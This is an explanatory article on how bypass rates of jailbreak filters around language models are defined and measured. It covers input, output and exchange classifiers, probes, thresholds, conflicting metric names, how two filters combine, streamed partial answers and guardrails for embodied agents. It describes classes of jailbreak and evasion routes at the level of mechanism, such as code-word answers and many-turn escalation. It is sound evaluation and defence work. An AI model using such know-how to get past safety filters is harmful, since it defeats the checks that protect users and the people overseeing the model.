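# Bypass rates of input and output filters under jailbreak attack: how they are measured and what they miss

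## What are input and output filters, and where do they stand in an AI system?

A large language model is a program that writes text one *token* (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from the text before it. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon. A *jailbreak* is an input, or a series of inputs, written to make an AI system give an answer its safeguards should prevent. Training alone has not stopped jailbreaks, so many companies also add *filters*, which are separate from the model's training and can block a request or an answer. An *input filter* reads the request before the model answers, and an *output filter* reads the model's answer without the request.

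The *bypass rate* is the share of attack attempts that no filter under test blocks, regardless of how the model answers. Its meaning depends on which filters the testers switched on, what text those filters received and how strictly the operator set them.

### One request, from user to answer

Suppose a student asks how manufacturers grow the virus for a live vaccine. The question is innocent, though it sits close to subjects that a cautious company would rather not discuss. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the route that the question takes as a nested expression:

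$$\text{Filter}\big(\text{LLM}(\text{Filter}(P))\big)$$

Here $P$ is the student's prompt and LLM is the language model. The inner filter handles the prompt, the model answers whatever comes through, and the outer filter handles the answer.

The input filter receives the student's words and, in some designs, the earlier conversation. It cannot check the answer, because the model hasn't produced one yet. The filter passes acceptable words to the model unchanged. The simplest way to handle the rest is to block them and return a stock apology, but some filters rewrite them instead. In *SoK*, a survey of what they call guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe designs that paraphrase or slightly scramble a prompt to try to break an attack while keeping the meaning of an honest question.

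A filter can also send a request to a different model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how this works for Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models. When a biology filter fires, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which has less biological ability, and the user gets an answer from that model instead.

Next, the model reads the whole conversation and may decline to answer. This is a *model refusal*, and it involves no filter. The model can also answer in part. OpenAI trained GPT-5 towards "safe completions", in which the model gives as much of an answer as it safely can. Whether a model declines may also depend on the user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained that model to refuse more readily when the company has flagged the user as potentially high risk. The model may therefore refuse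 requests from a tester's new account less often than requests from an account with a history of flags.

An output filter sees what the model wrote, which an input filter cannot, but it does not see the request, and some answers make sense only alongside the request. If a user and a model have agreed on code words, for example, the answer may read like a recipe for soup. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's remedy, an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request. It first assesses the request alone, then reads the answer in batches of tokens as the model produces them, interpreting each batch in the context of everything before it.

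Output filters are hard to time because most chat products display an answer while the model is still writing it. A filter that waits for the full answer either delays the display or acts after the user has seen the text. OpenAI may delay the stream for a user who appears to be violating its policies, and if the output fails the extra checks, the user sees none of it. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, covers stops before any output and stops partway through. In the second case, Anthropic asks developers to discard the partial text. An attacker has no reason to do so, and if the harmful part came early, the partial text may still be useful to them.

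Users cannot always tell from what they see whether a filter intervened or the model itself refused. Anthropic's API returns the same stop reason, "refusal", in both cases, and Anthropic directs developers to a separate category field to tell them apart. That field can be empty when a refusal fits none of the named policy areas.

Rerouting also makes bypasses harder to count. After a conversation falls back to another model, Anthropic may send later turns to that model for about an hour without trying the original first. A tester who keeps attacking in the same conversation could therefore be testing the wrong system. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, addresses this by recording which model served each answer, as UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains.

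Companies also look for misuse across multiple requests. OpenAI uses systems on its GPT-5.6 models to look for unsafe patterns across conversations. It warns customers whose requests repeatedly score as high risk, then cuts off their access if the requests continue. For suspicious cybersecurity activity, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* also lists temporary suspension and human review. These measures can stop attackers even if each of their messages got past the filters.

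### How a filter decides

A filter's position in the system is separate from the method it uses to reach a decision. Most of the methods below can check either the model's input or its output.

The oldest method is the *keyword rule*, which blocks text that contains a listed word or matches a pattern, such as the format of a telephone number. These rules are fast, need little compute and are easy to inspect, but they miss anything their lists and patterns don't cover. They are still used for material that others have already catalogued. For example, OpenAI (2025) uses blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, alongside trained classifiers, to detect child sexual abuse material.

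A *perplexity check* ignores the topic and asks whether the text is statistically odd. It runs the text through a language model and records how probable the model found each token, given the tokens before it. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose scores low and a string of random fragments scores very high, so the filter blocks anything above a chosen value. Wang and colleagues list two examples, Detecting Perplexity and Perplexity Filter, both research designs from 2023. Both target attacks that contain gibberish, so they don't detect fluent attacks.

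A *trained classifier* learns from examples. Developers label texts as harmful or harmless, then adjust a network, usually much smaller than the model it protects, until it gives the harmful texts high scores and the harmless ones low scores. Anthropic trained Fable 5's biology filters this way, using data it developed from a "constitution" it had written, a set of rules on which biology content to allow and which to safeguard. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free classifier that developers at other companies can use. It returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. The classifier doesn't block content itself, and OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. OpenAI also notes that even a refusal can set off the flag if it discusses harmful content.

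The fourth method is to ask a general *language model* for a verdict. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did this for cyberattack requests by sending each request to Gemini 2.5 Flash with a fixed set of instructions and taking the decision from its reply. A language model understands paraphrase and context far better than a list does. It is also expensive, and using one as capable as the protected model could double the cost of every exchange. This method overlaps with trained classifiers, since developers can train a language model further for this one task, as Cunningham and colleagues did to make a filter out of Claude Haiku 4.5.

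A *probe* reads no text at all. While a language model processes a request, it turns each token into long lists of numbers, its *activations*, which hold the model's working representation of the text. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. In the simplest version in Kramár and colleagues, the probe takes the activations $x_j$ of each token $j$ from one middle layer of the model, multiplies them by learned weights $w$, averages over all $n$ tokens, adds a learned constant $b$ and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1:

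$$s=\sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}w^{\top}x_j+b\right)$$

Averaging token scores works poorly on long inputs, because a few dangerous lines barely change the average across many thousands of tokens. Kramár and colleagues therefore also built probes that use the highest-scoring token or short stretch instead. Cunningham and colleagues' probe runs while the answer is being generated, and one stray token with a high score could cut off a harmless reply, so they use a moving average of recent scores.

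Probes require little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations they use. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier of 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Only someone with access to the model's internals can run a probe. Google has put probes into the versions of Gemini that the public uses, and OpenAI serves GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra with "activation classifiers" that can stop an answer during generation.

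These methods can also be used in sequence. In a *cascade*, a filter that needs little computing checks everything and escalates doubtful cases to one that needs more. Kramár and colleagues use a probe alone when its score is clearly high or low, and send only the cases in between to Gemini. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, a probe can escalate an exchange but not block it. The system then bases its decision on a combination of the two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the second classifier. Escalation saves a great deal of computing, but an attack that keeps the first filter's score low never reaches the second filter.

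### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Most of these filters produce a score, and somebody has to choose a *threshold*, the value above which the filter blocks. With a threshold of 0.5, a filter blocks a request that scores 0.6. If the threshold is raised to 0.7, the same filter lets the same request through. Each decision then has one of four outcomes.

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through |
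|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | true positive | false negative |
| **Harmless** | false positive | true negative |

"Positive" here means only that the filter fired. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless requests (the bottom row) that the filter blocks. The *false-negative rate* is the share of harmful requests (the top row) that it lets through. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. A test that sends only attacks fills only the top row, so a filter that blocked every message would get a perfect score.

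In Xin and colleagues' formula for the share of attacks that pass, FP marks a harmful text that the filter let through. Most people would call such a text a false negative, and it would count as one in the table above.

Developers choose thresholds in different ways. Kramár and colleagues pick the value that minimises a weighted mix of both kinds of error on a separate set of examples, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily. For several of their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues fix the rate of false alarms first, by setting the threshold so that the classifier flags 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then measure how many attacks it stops. Two filters with the same bypass rate may have very different thresholds, so comparing their bypass rates means little without knowing both thresholds.

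The rows of the table also depend on a choice. Anthropic defines a false positive as a filter firing on "out-of-scope" content, and the company decides the scope. It counts professional virology as dual-use, meaning useful for good or harm, and deliberately blocks it on Fable 5, so blocking a virologist's honest question counts as a true positive. The filter also blocks very likely benign requests around the scope as a safety margin. This margin was wide at first. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" in June 2026 caused the system to switch to a weaker model.

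### The main classes of jailbreak

Attackers have several ways to land in the "lets through" column, and researchers sort them by how the attack works.

*Optimised text* comes from a search program that repeatedly alters a prompt and keeps the changes that make a harmful answer more likely. Some of these programs produce unreadable strings, which perplexity checks are meant to catch, but others search only among readable sentences.

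*Persuasion and role-play* keep the request readable but put it in a context that makes a harmful answer seem justified or fictional. People write many of these prompts by hand, but an attacker can also use a second language model to write a prompt and revise it after each failure.

*Disguised wording* hides the subject of a request from a filter but still lets the protected model work it out. The answer may be disguised too, and exchange classifiers are meant to handle that case.

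In a *many-turn conversation*, the attacker starts with harmless questions and moves towards the goal in small steps. No single message has to look alarming, so a filter that reads one message at a time is more likely to miss the attack than one that reads the whole session.

Researchers classify attacks differently. Wang and colleagues put attacks written by a second language model in a separate class. Xin and colleagues do the same and add a class for attacks that exploit a model's ability to work with code and outside tools. A single attack can also belong to several classes, such as a disguised request spread over many turns. A bypass rate for "role-play attacks" may therefore cover different sets of attacks in different studies.

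### Why the filters need their own measurements

Most early jailbreak research tested models without filters. Researchers sent attacks straight to a model, had a judge (a person or another model) decide whether each answer was harmful, and reported the share of attacks that succeeded. Xin and colleagues point out that well-known public test sets such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench concentrate on how effective the attacks are, and that content filters, though often mentioned as a defence, had rarely been tested systematically against jailbreaks. According to Wang and colleagues, research on filters tended to report how many attacks a filter stopped, but not how much delay it added, how much computing it required or how many users it wrongly blocked.

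A success rate measured on a bare model therefore does not carry over to a product built on that model. The attack may depend on a strange string that a lightweight input check would catch, or it may draw out an answer so explicit that any output filter would stop it. It may also pass both filters. The bare model was tested without filters, so its success rate does not show which of these would happen.

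## What exactly does a bypass rate count?

A bypass rate is the fraction of attacks that get past the filters. To interpret one, you need to know which attacks the testers included in the denominator and what they counted as getting past. Xin and colleagues give formulas for both, so their study is a good place to start.

### The formulas

Xin and colleagues merged five public sets of test questions and removed requests that overlapped in meaning, which left 417 harmful requests in ten categories. They paired each one with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions is paired with one about the history of bomb technology. The harmless requests are for measuring false alarms and don't enter the formulas below. For the harmful requests, they ran ten published attack methods against seven models (not every method against every model) and checked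 the prompts and answers with six filters. They used GPT-4 as the judge.

The formulas use one attack prompt per harmful request, or goal, so the rates are shares of goals. These can differ a great deal from shares of messages sent, because some attack tools try many prompts before settling on one. TAP, in which a second language model writes and revises the prompts, went through about two rounds per goal in one of the tests.

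For goal number $i$, let $I_i=1$ if the filter flags the prompt, $O_i=1$ if it flags the model's answer, and $J_i=1$ if the judge finds the answer harmful. Each is 0 otherwise. With $N$ goals, and in slightly simpler notation than the original, the four rates are:

$$\text{model attack success rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i$$

$$\text{input detection rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}I_i\qquad \text{output detection rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}O_i$$

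$$\text{pass rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-I_i)(1-O_i)$$

The pass rate is the bypass rate for the input and output filters combined. A goal counts toward it only if the filters flag neither the prompt nor the answer.

Xin and colleagues also state when an attack should count as a real success: the prompt passes, the answer passes, and the judge finds harm in what comes out. Averaging that condition over all goals gives the end-to-end success rate:

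$$\text{end-to-end success rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-I_i)(1-O_i)J_i$$

The pass rate omits $J_i$, the last part of the paper's condition. If a prompt gets past the input filter and the model replies with an apology, the output filter finds nothing to flag and the attack counts as a pass. In one extreme case, a role-play attack on the open model Qwen2.5-7B had a success rate of 0.00 with no filter but a pass rate of 0.27 with OpenAI's moderation classifier.

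The study's tables shade a pass rate red when it is higher than the bare model's attack success rate. Red means that some of the attacks that got past the filter got no harmful output from the model, not that adding the filter helped the attacker.

The published rates put limits on the missing end-to-end success rate. It can't exceed either the pass rate or the model attack success rate, and it can't fall below their sum minus 100%. For TAP on the open model Mistral-7B, with OpenAI's classifier, the model attack success rate is 98% and the pass rate is 28%, so end-to-end success must lie between 26% and 28%. On GPT-4-Turbo the rates are 66% and 38%, so end-to-end success could be anywhere from 4% to 38%. The pass rate is a good substitute for end-to-end success when the model nearly always complies, but it is much less informative when the model often refuses.

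### One hundred attacks

Suppose a tester has 100 attack prompts, one per goal, and a product with an input filter and an output filter. To fill in every term, the tester also runs all 100 prompts on the bare model and gives every answer to both the output filter and the judge. The invented results are:

| | Harmful answer from the bare model | No harmful answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter blocks the prompt | 38 | 12 | 50 |
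| Prompt passes, output filter blocks the answer | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Prompt and answer both pass | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

One more number is needed. The output filter also flags 26 of the 38 harmful answers in the top row.

The model attack success rate is 60%, since the bare model gave 60 harmful answers. The input detection rate is 50%. The output detection rate is 42%, since the output filter flagged 16 answers in the middle row and 26 in the top row. The pass rate is 34% and the end-to-end success rate is 6%.

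The 42% includes answers to the 50 prompts in the top row. In live use the input filter would have stopped those prompts, so the model would never have answered them. The output filter would have received only the other 50 answers and blocked 16 of them, or 32%. Xin and colleagues' formula divides by all goals, so their output detection rate also includes answers that exist only because the testers ran the model without filters.

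### Changing the denominator

The 34% pass rate is calculated over all 100 attacks. A tester could reasonably use a smaller group of them, and the rate would differ greatly even with the same filters.

| Attacks in the denominator | Number | Of these, past both filters | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 100 | 34 | 34% |
| Attacks that beat the bare model | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Attacks that reached the output filter | 50 | 34 | 68% |
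| Attacks that reached the output filter with a harmful answer | 22 | 6 | 27% |

One reason to count only attacks that succeed against the model without a filter is that failed jailbreaks harm nobody. Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, describe a filter that reads a model's internal activations, and they discarded prompts that failed to draw a harmful answer in order to study only successful jailbreaks. But this restriction makes the filter's score depend on the model behind it. If the company replaces that model with one that refuses more often, fewer attacks are included in the denominator, and the bypass rate may rise or fall even if the filter hasn't changed.

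The output filter's 68% was tested only on attacks that the input filter missed, which may well be harder to detect than the average attack. The figure describes how the output filter performs in that position, so it can't be fairly compared with the score of an output filter that works alone and checks every attack.

How much the choice matters depends on how often the attacks work. In Xin and colleagues' breakdown for Mistral-7B, OpenAI's classifier checked only the input and missed 66% of all prompts from one disguised-wording attack. The attack worked against the bare model 85% of the time, and the classifier missed 62% of those successful prompts (53 out of every 85). The two rates are close because the second leaves out only 15% of the prompts. In the invented example, the bare model resisted 40 attacks, and most of the attacks that passed the filter were among those 40, so the rate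 fell from 34% to 10%.

### One name, several rates

Researchers also report these quantities under names that overlap, and "defence success rate" is the worst offender.

*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tests a defence that changes the model's activations as it runs. The paper defines the defence success rate as the share of jailbreak queries that get a response containing any of 18 refusal phrases, including "Sorry", "I cannot" and "As an". A harmful answer containing the words "As an example" would therefore count as a successful defence, while a refusal in unlisted words would count as a failure.

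The method also fails to distinguish a filter's blocks from the model's own harmless answers. In the invented example, suppose that both filters reply to anything they block with "I'm sorry", and that the model uses a listed phrase in all 28 of its harmless answers to attacks that passed. A phrase count on what the user sees then gives a defence success rate of 94%, while counting only the attacks that a filter blocked gives 66%.

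*RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a "defence success rate" of 90% for repairing vulnerable software and 45% for improving a filter against jailbreaks. In the software task, an attack can fail because the defender broke the program. The paper therefore counts a "true" success only if the program still works after the repair, while its "fake" rate also includes cases where the program may no longer work. In the comparison system, the two rates differed by as much as 60 percentage points. A jailbreak filter that blocks everything would similarly get a high success rate without being usable.

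Wu, Wang and Liao (2025), in *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, define a "defence efficacy rate" that does take harmless requests into account. It is overall accuracy, the share of all requests that the system handles correctly:

$$\text{defence efficacy rate}=\frac{\text{attacks blocked}+\text{harmless requests allowed}}{\text{all requests}}$$

Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of requests. If the test also includes 900 harmless requests alongside the 100 attacks, and the filters let all 900 through, the system is right about 966 of 1,000 requests. Its efficacy is then 96.6%, even though 34 of the attacks got past. With both filters switched off, the efficacy would still be 90%.

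Wu and colleagues tested their system on a set of many-turn jailbreaks that contains no harmless requests, so the experiment doesn't measure the half of the metric that concerns ordinary users. One term of the formula is then zero, and the metric reduces to the share of attacks blocked. Their results table lists this share as "DSR" (defence success rate), with 98.05% for their system and 19.96% for GPT-4o's own defences.

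"ASR" usually means attack success rate, where a higher number is worse for the defender. Aswal and Hudelot instead use it for "attack safety rate", the share of unsafe prompts that the model itself refuses or evades, so higher is better. They report an ASR of 0.216 for a small Llama model, which means it resisted about one unsafe prompt in five. A reader who assumed the usual meaning would think it resisted almost four in five.

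That 0.216 is also hard to square with discarding prompts that failed on the model. If that step had covered the test prompts, the model should have refused almost none of those left. Either the step covered only other prompts, or the model answered differently on a later run.

Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, use "defence failure rate" for the share of jailbreaks that a filter misses, which is a bypass rate. When Meta's LlamaGuard 2 read only the prompts, it detected 71.6% of one set of optimised attacks, so its failure rate was 28.4%. Their "post-model guard" is an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and response together, so its failure rate is not directly comparable with that of an output filter, which reads only the response.

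Applied to the same 100 invented attacks, the definitions give these values:

| Name | Used by | What goes in the numerator | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Xin and colleagues | Attacks with neither prompt nor answer flagged | 34% |
| Defence failure rate | Cai and colleagues | Jailbreaks missed | 34% |
| Defence success rate | Wu and colleagues, results | Attacks blocked | 66% |
| Defence success rate | Gao and colleagues | Responses with a refusal phrase | 94% |
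| Defence efficacy rate | Wu and colleagues, definition | All correct decisions | 96.6%, with 900 harmless requests added |
| ASR, as attack success rate | Xin and colleagues | Harmful answers from the bare model | 60% |
| ASR, as attack safety rate | Aswal and Hudelot | Attacks the bare model refuses or evades | 40% |

### How two filters combine

If an input filter and an output filter each miss 10% of attacks, their joint bypass rate can be anywhere from 0% to 10%, not necessarily the 1% obtained by multiplying the two rates.

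Let $a$ be the share of prompts that the input filter lets through, and $b$ the share of all answers that the output filter lets through. Then

$$\max(0,\;a+b-1)\;\le\;\text{joint pass rate}\;\le\;\min(a,b)$$

The upper limit holds because an attack that passes both filters must pass each one. The joint rate reaches this limit when one filter catches nothing that the other misses. It falls to the lower limit when the attacks caught by the two filters overlap as little as possible. The product $a\times b$ lies between the limits and is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that an answer is equally likely to get past the output filter whether or not its prompt got past the input filter.

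Published results make it possible to test this. For TAP on GPT-4-Turbo, Xin and colleagues report that OpenAI's classifier detected 0.61 of the prompts and 0.16 of the answers, so $a=0.39$ and $b=0.84$. If the two checks were independent, the joint pass rate would be 0.33. The lowest and highest possible rates are 0.23 and 0.39, and the reported rate is 0.38, close to the upper limit. The output check flagged 16% of the answers, but nearly all of those came from prompts that the input check had already caught, so adding the output check lowered the pass rate by only about one percentage point.

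The results for Mistral-7B with the same classifier are similar. The joint pass rate is above the product for seven of the nine attacks, equal to it for one, and slightly below it for one. The largest relative gap is for PAIR, another attack in which a second language model writes the prompts. Its joint pass rate would be 0.06 under independence, but the reported rate is 0.18.

A likely reason is that the same classifier checks both the prompt and the answer. If it fails to recognise a subject in the prompt, it may well fail to recognise it in the answer too. Two filters with different training data or methods might share fewer blind spots, but a company would have to test them together to find out, rather than assume it by multiplying their separate scores.

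Checking figures against the same inequality can also reveal mistakes, and some of the published figures violate it. For PAIR on GPT-4-Turbo, OpenAI's classifier detected 0.57 of the prompts, so at most 0.43 of the attacks could have passed both checks, but the reported pass rate is 0.50. Peer review did not correct the problem, since the figures are the same in the December 2025 preprint and the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026.

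Five of the six filters in the study check both prompts and answers, which gives 305 combinations of model, attack and filter. In 12 of them, the pass rate exceeds its upper limit by more than rounding can explain. At least one of these looks like a copying error. For a disguised-wording attack on Mistral-7B, the table lists the InjecGuard filter as detecting 3% of prompts, but a figure in the same paper gives 80%. In that figure, GradSafe detects 3%, and its results are in the next columns of the table. The PAIR result may also be a copying error, since the same output detection rate (0.12) and pass rate (0.50) appear for PAIR on GPT-4o, where the lower input detection rate makes them possible. Xin and colleagues don't comment on either case.

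A rate can be within the limits and still be wrong. For another disguised-wording attack on Mistral-7B, the table lists OpenAI's input detection rate as 70%, but the figure shows 32%. Only the record of each prompt and each decision could show which is correct.

This error may have little effect on the study's averages. If the impossible 0.50 were lowered to 0.43, the average pass rate for PAIR on GPT-4-Turbo across all six filters would drop from 19% to 18%. The other 293 combinations, including the TAP figures used above, are within the upper limit, so there is no sign of a general fault in the calculation. But a single number from these tables is weak evidence and should be checked against the two detection rates beside it before being quoted.

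### Answers that a filter stops midway

All these formulas assume that the filter makes one decision about a finished answer. When a product streams its answers, an output filter may flag an answer after the user has read several paragraphs of it.

Neither the bypass rate nor the end-to-end success rate includes such an attack, because a filter blocked it. The user may still have received something harmful, so a tester has to record this outcome separately.

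What matters is how much text reached the user. Suppose the filter fires when the model has written $s$ tokens, and the product always holds back the latest $d$ tokens for checking. The user has then received

$$\max(0,\;s-d)$$

tokens. If the product holds back the whole answer until the checks are complete, the user has received none. The judge should read exactly the part that was delivered, since the full answer may contain harm that the user never saw.

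In the invented example, the output filter blocked 16 answers. Suppose the judge finds that in 5 of them, the part delivered before the block was already harmful. The bypass rate is still 34% and the end-to-end success rate is still 6%, but harmful text reached the user in 11% of attacks. A tester who reports only the first two figures leaves out those 5 cases, and counting them as bypasses would hide that the filter blocked them.

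The judge's instructions may also need to change. Xin and colleagues told GPT-4 to rate answers from 1 to 10 and to reserve 10 for answers that fully break the rules and comprehensively complete the task. An answer that stops halfway would probably score lower, even if it already contained the dangerous part.

The testing software can also lose the evidence. If it follows Anthropic's advice to discard partial text, it will record that nothing was delivered, even though some text was. Testers should save the text as it arrives, before any clean-up.

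Evaluators should also record why each answer ended. Xin and colleagues standardised answers to 512 tokens, and Gao and colleagues capped theirs at 128. A cap can end an answer before the harmful part begins, so the attack looks like a failure even though no filter fired and the model never refused.

Some filters rewrite an answer instead of blocking it. Part of Wu and colleagues' system, for example, removes usable detail from dangerous replies. Under Xin and colleagues' condition for success, an attack fails once the filter flags the answer, even if the rewritten version is still harmful. Testers therefore need to record the filter's decision separately from the judge's verdict on the delivered text.

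## If a request gets past the filter, has the model been broken?

A request that gets past a filter has reached the model but has not necessarily broken it, because the model may still refuse the request or answer it badly. Filters also stop some requests that the model would have answered in full.

### Four cases

With one filter and one model, there are four cases. In the table, "complies" means the model gives a harmful answer, and "refuses" covers every other reply, including harmless ones that avoid the question.

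| | Model complies | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter passes** | Harm reaches the user | A bypass, but no harm |
| **Filter blocks** | The filter prevented harm | The block changed nothing |

The bypass rate is the share of attacks in the top row, the model attack success rate is the share in the left column, and the end-to-end success rate is the share in the top-left cell. When an input filter blocks a request, you can tell which column the request belongs in only by running it on the model without the filter.

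Xin and colleagues' results for the open model Qwen2.5-7B include both mixed cases. In one, DeepInception, the role-play attack from the previous section, had a 27% pass rate with OpenAI's classifier but drew no harmful answers.

The same attack works far better on Vicuna-7B, an older open model, which gave a harmful answer 62% of the time. The pass rate with OpenAI's classifier was 26%, almost the same as on Qwen. End-to-end success was 0% on Qwen and could have been as high as 26% on Vicuna, but nobody could guess that from the pass rates. (The Vicuna row seems to have two other filters' results the wrong way round, though OpenAI's figures in it are consistent with one another.)

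The reverse case is an optimised-text attack that succeeded against the bare Qwen model 99% of the time. OpenAI's classifier flagged every prompt in this attack. GradSafe, which checks only prompts, did worse than OpenAI's classifier against both attacks. It let through 85% of the role-play attempts, none of which drew a harmful answer, and 29% of the optimised ones. Since the model almost always complied with the optimised attack, at least 28% of those attempts passed the filter and drew a harmful answer, so this attack produced practically all the harmful answers despite its much lower bypass rate.

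The same gap appears when models act through software tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) separates how often a model attempts a forbidden action from how often the action takes effect. In one stress condition, Llama 3.1 had an attempt rate of 82% and an effect rate of 41%, because the environment blocked half of the attempts. A tester who looked only at outcomes would have judged the model safer than it was.

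### A chain of four probabilities

With filters on both sides of the model, an attack has to get through several steps in order. Let $I$ mean that the prompt passes the input filter, $C$ that the model complies, $O$ that the answer passes the output filter, and $U$ that the answer is usable, meaning correct and detailed enough to help the attacker. Then

$$P(\text{success})=P(I)\times P(C\mid I)\times P(O\mid I,C)\times P(U\mid I,C,O)$$

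The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor covers only the attacks that survived the earlier steps. The invented 100 attacks from the previous section supply the first three factors. The input filter let through 50 of the 100 prompts, the model gave harmful answers to 22 of those 50, and the output filter missed 6 of those 22. Suppose a specialist then finds that 3 of the 6 answers are usable:

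$$\frac{50}{100}\times\frac{22}{50}\times\frac{6}{22}\times\frac{3}{6}=\frac{3}{100}$$

Without the last factor, the product is the 6% end-to-end success rate calculated earlier. A tester reports 3% if the judge requires a usable answer and 6% if it doesn't.

As with two filters, multiplying separately measured rates can give the wrong answer. In the example, the input filter passes 50% of prompts, the bare model complies with 60% of all attacks, and the output filter misses 18 of the 60 harmful answers, or 30%. The product is 9%, but the true rate is 6%. The product is too high mainly because the model complied with only 44% of the prompts that got past the input filter, compared with 60% of all attacks. If the prompts that got past the filter had also been the most likely to make the model comply, the product could have been too low.

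In the same chain, the bypass rate can rise while the product gets safer. Suppose the company installs a model that complies with 11 of the 50 prompts instead of 22, and the output filter misses 3 of those 11 answers. End-to-end success, without the usability step, falls from 6% to 3%. But the model now gives harmless replies to the other 39 prompts, and all of them pass the output filter, so the bypass rate rises from 34% to 42%.

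### When the harm is physical

A tester can often check the result of a robot's actions, such as whether the stove is on, while a judge has to decide whether a chatbot's answer was harmful. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to measure bypass and harm separately. An embodied agent is a language model that controls a body, in this case a simulated one in a simulated house. The paper's first author also led the *SoK* survey described earlier.

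The agent used GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2 to turn an instruction into a sequence of actions, drawn from 17 basic skills. The researchers applied five attacks to 300 unsafe household instructions, which covered ten kinds of risk such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. Three attacks use fixed templates, and two search automatically for better wording. The researchers also used 300 safe instructions to test whether the agent could still do ordinary work.

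The six filters, which the paper calls guardrails, run at different stages. Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are trained classifiers that can check either the instruction or the finished plan, with or without the agent's camera image. MADRA has several language models debate the instruction. RoboGuard checks the plan against formal safety rules and requests a new plan if it finds a violation. AgentSpec and RoboSafe check each action just before the agent carries it out. AgentSpec uses fixed rules, while RoboSafe uses safety conditions generated by a language model and can also request a corrected plan.

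The *bypass rate* in this benchmark is the share of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes. The *hazard success rate* is the share in which the harm happens in the simulator. The researchers compared the final state of the objects in the house with the state specified in the test set, if there was one. For the other tasks, GPT-4o judged the agent's actions against a reference plan.

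The table gives averages over the five attacks, in per cent, and the false-positive rates on safe instructions for the DeepSeek agent. The two classifiers here check the instruction without an image.

| Guardrail | Bypass, GPT-4o | Hazard, GPT-4o | Bypass, DeepSeek | Hazard, DeepSeek | False positives, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.74 | – | 41.91 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 40.00 | 20.10 | 40.31 | 17.69 | 2.68 |
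| EMBGuard | 33.07 | 19.72 | 32.06 | 17.47 | 18.06 |
| MADRA | 22.08 | 13.41 | 47.91 | 24.60 | 5.67 |
| RoboGuard | 82.05 | 23.85 | 92.67 | 23.70 | 3.34 |
| AgentSpec | 80.47 | 35.55 | 79.86 | 31.56 | 3.68 |
| RoboSafe | 7.24 | 5.75 | 22.54 | 15.07 | 74.92 |

With GPT-4o, RoboGuard let through twice as many attacks as Llama Guard, but their hazard rates were less than four points apart.

Wang and colleagues point out that an agent doesn't always succeed in carrying out an instruction that gets past the guardrail. With no guardrail installed, every instruction reached the GPT-4o agent, but fewer than half led to harm. The same agent completed only 64.77% of the safe tasks, so some instructions probably caused no harm only because the agent failed to carry them out. A more capable agent might cause harm with more of the same instructions.

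RoboGuard's figures are harder to explain. The paper attributes them to replanning, since a new plan may avoid the harm. But if a bypass is an episode in which the guardrail never intervenes, an episode in which it forces a new plan shouldn't count as one. The reported hazard rates are also lower than that definition allows. With GPT-4o, RoboGuard intervened in about 18% of episodes. Even if all of those would otherwise have ended in harm, the hazard rate would have dropped only from 47.74% to 29.79%, but the reported rate is 23.85%. With DeepSeek, the same calculation gives 34.58%, compared with a reported 23.70%.

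The most likely explanation is that the benchmark counts an episode as a bypass when RoboGuard requires a new plan and the agent then carries out that plan. If so, the 82% includes attacks that RoboGuard had made harmless, and comparing it with Llama Guard's 40% makes RoboGuard look worse than it is.

A guardrail can also intervene without preventing the harm. Under one automated attack on the GPT-4o agent, RoboSafe's hazard rate (4.35%) was higher than its bypass rate (4.01%). The difference is one episode out of about 300, in which the harm happened even though RoboSafe had intervened. A guardrail that checks individual actions may step in after the agent has carried out part of the plan, and a corrected plan can also be unsafe.

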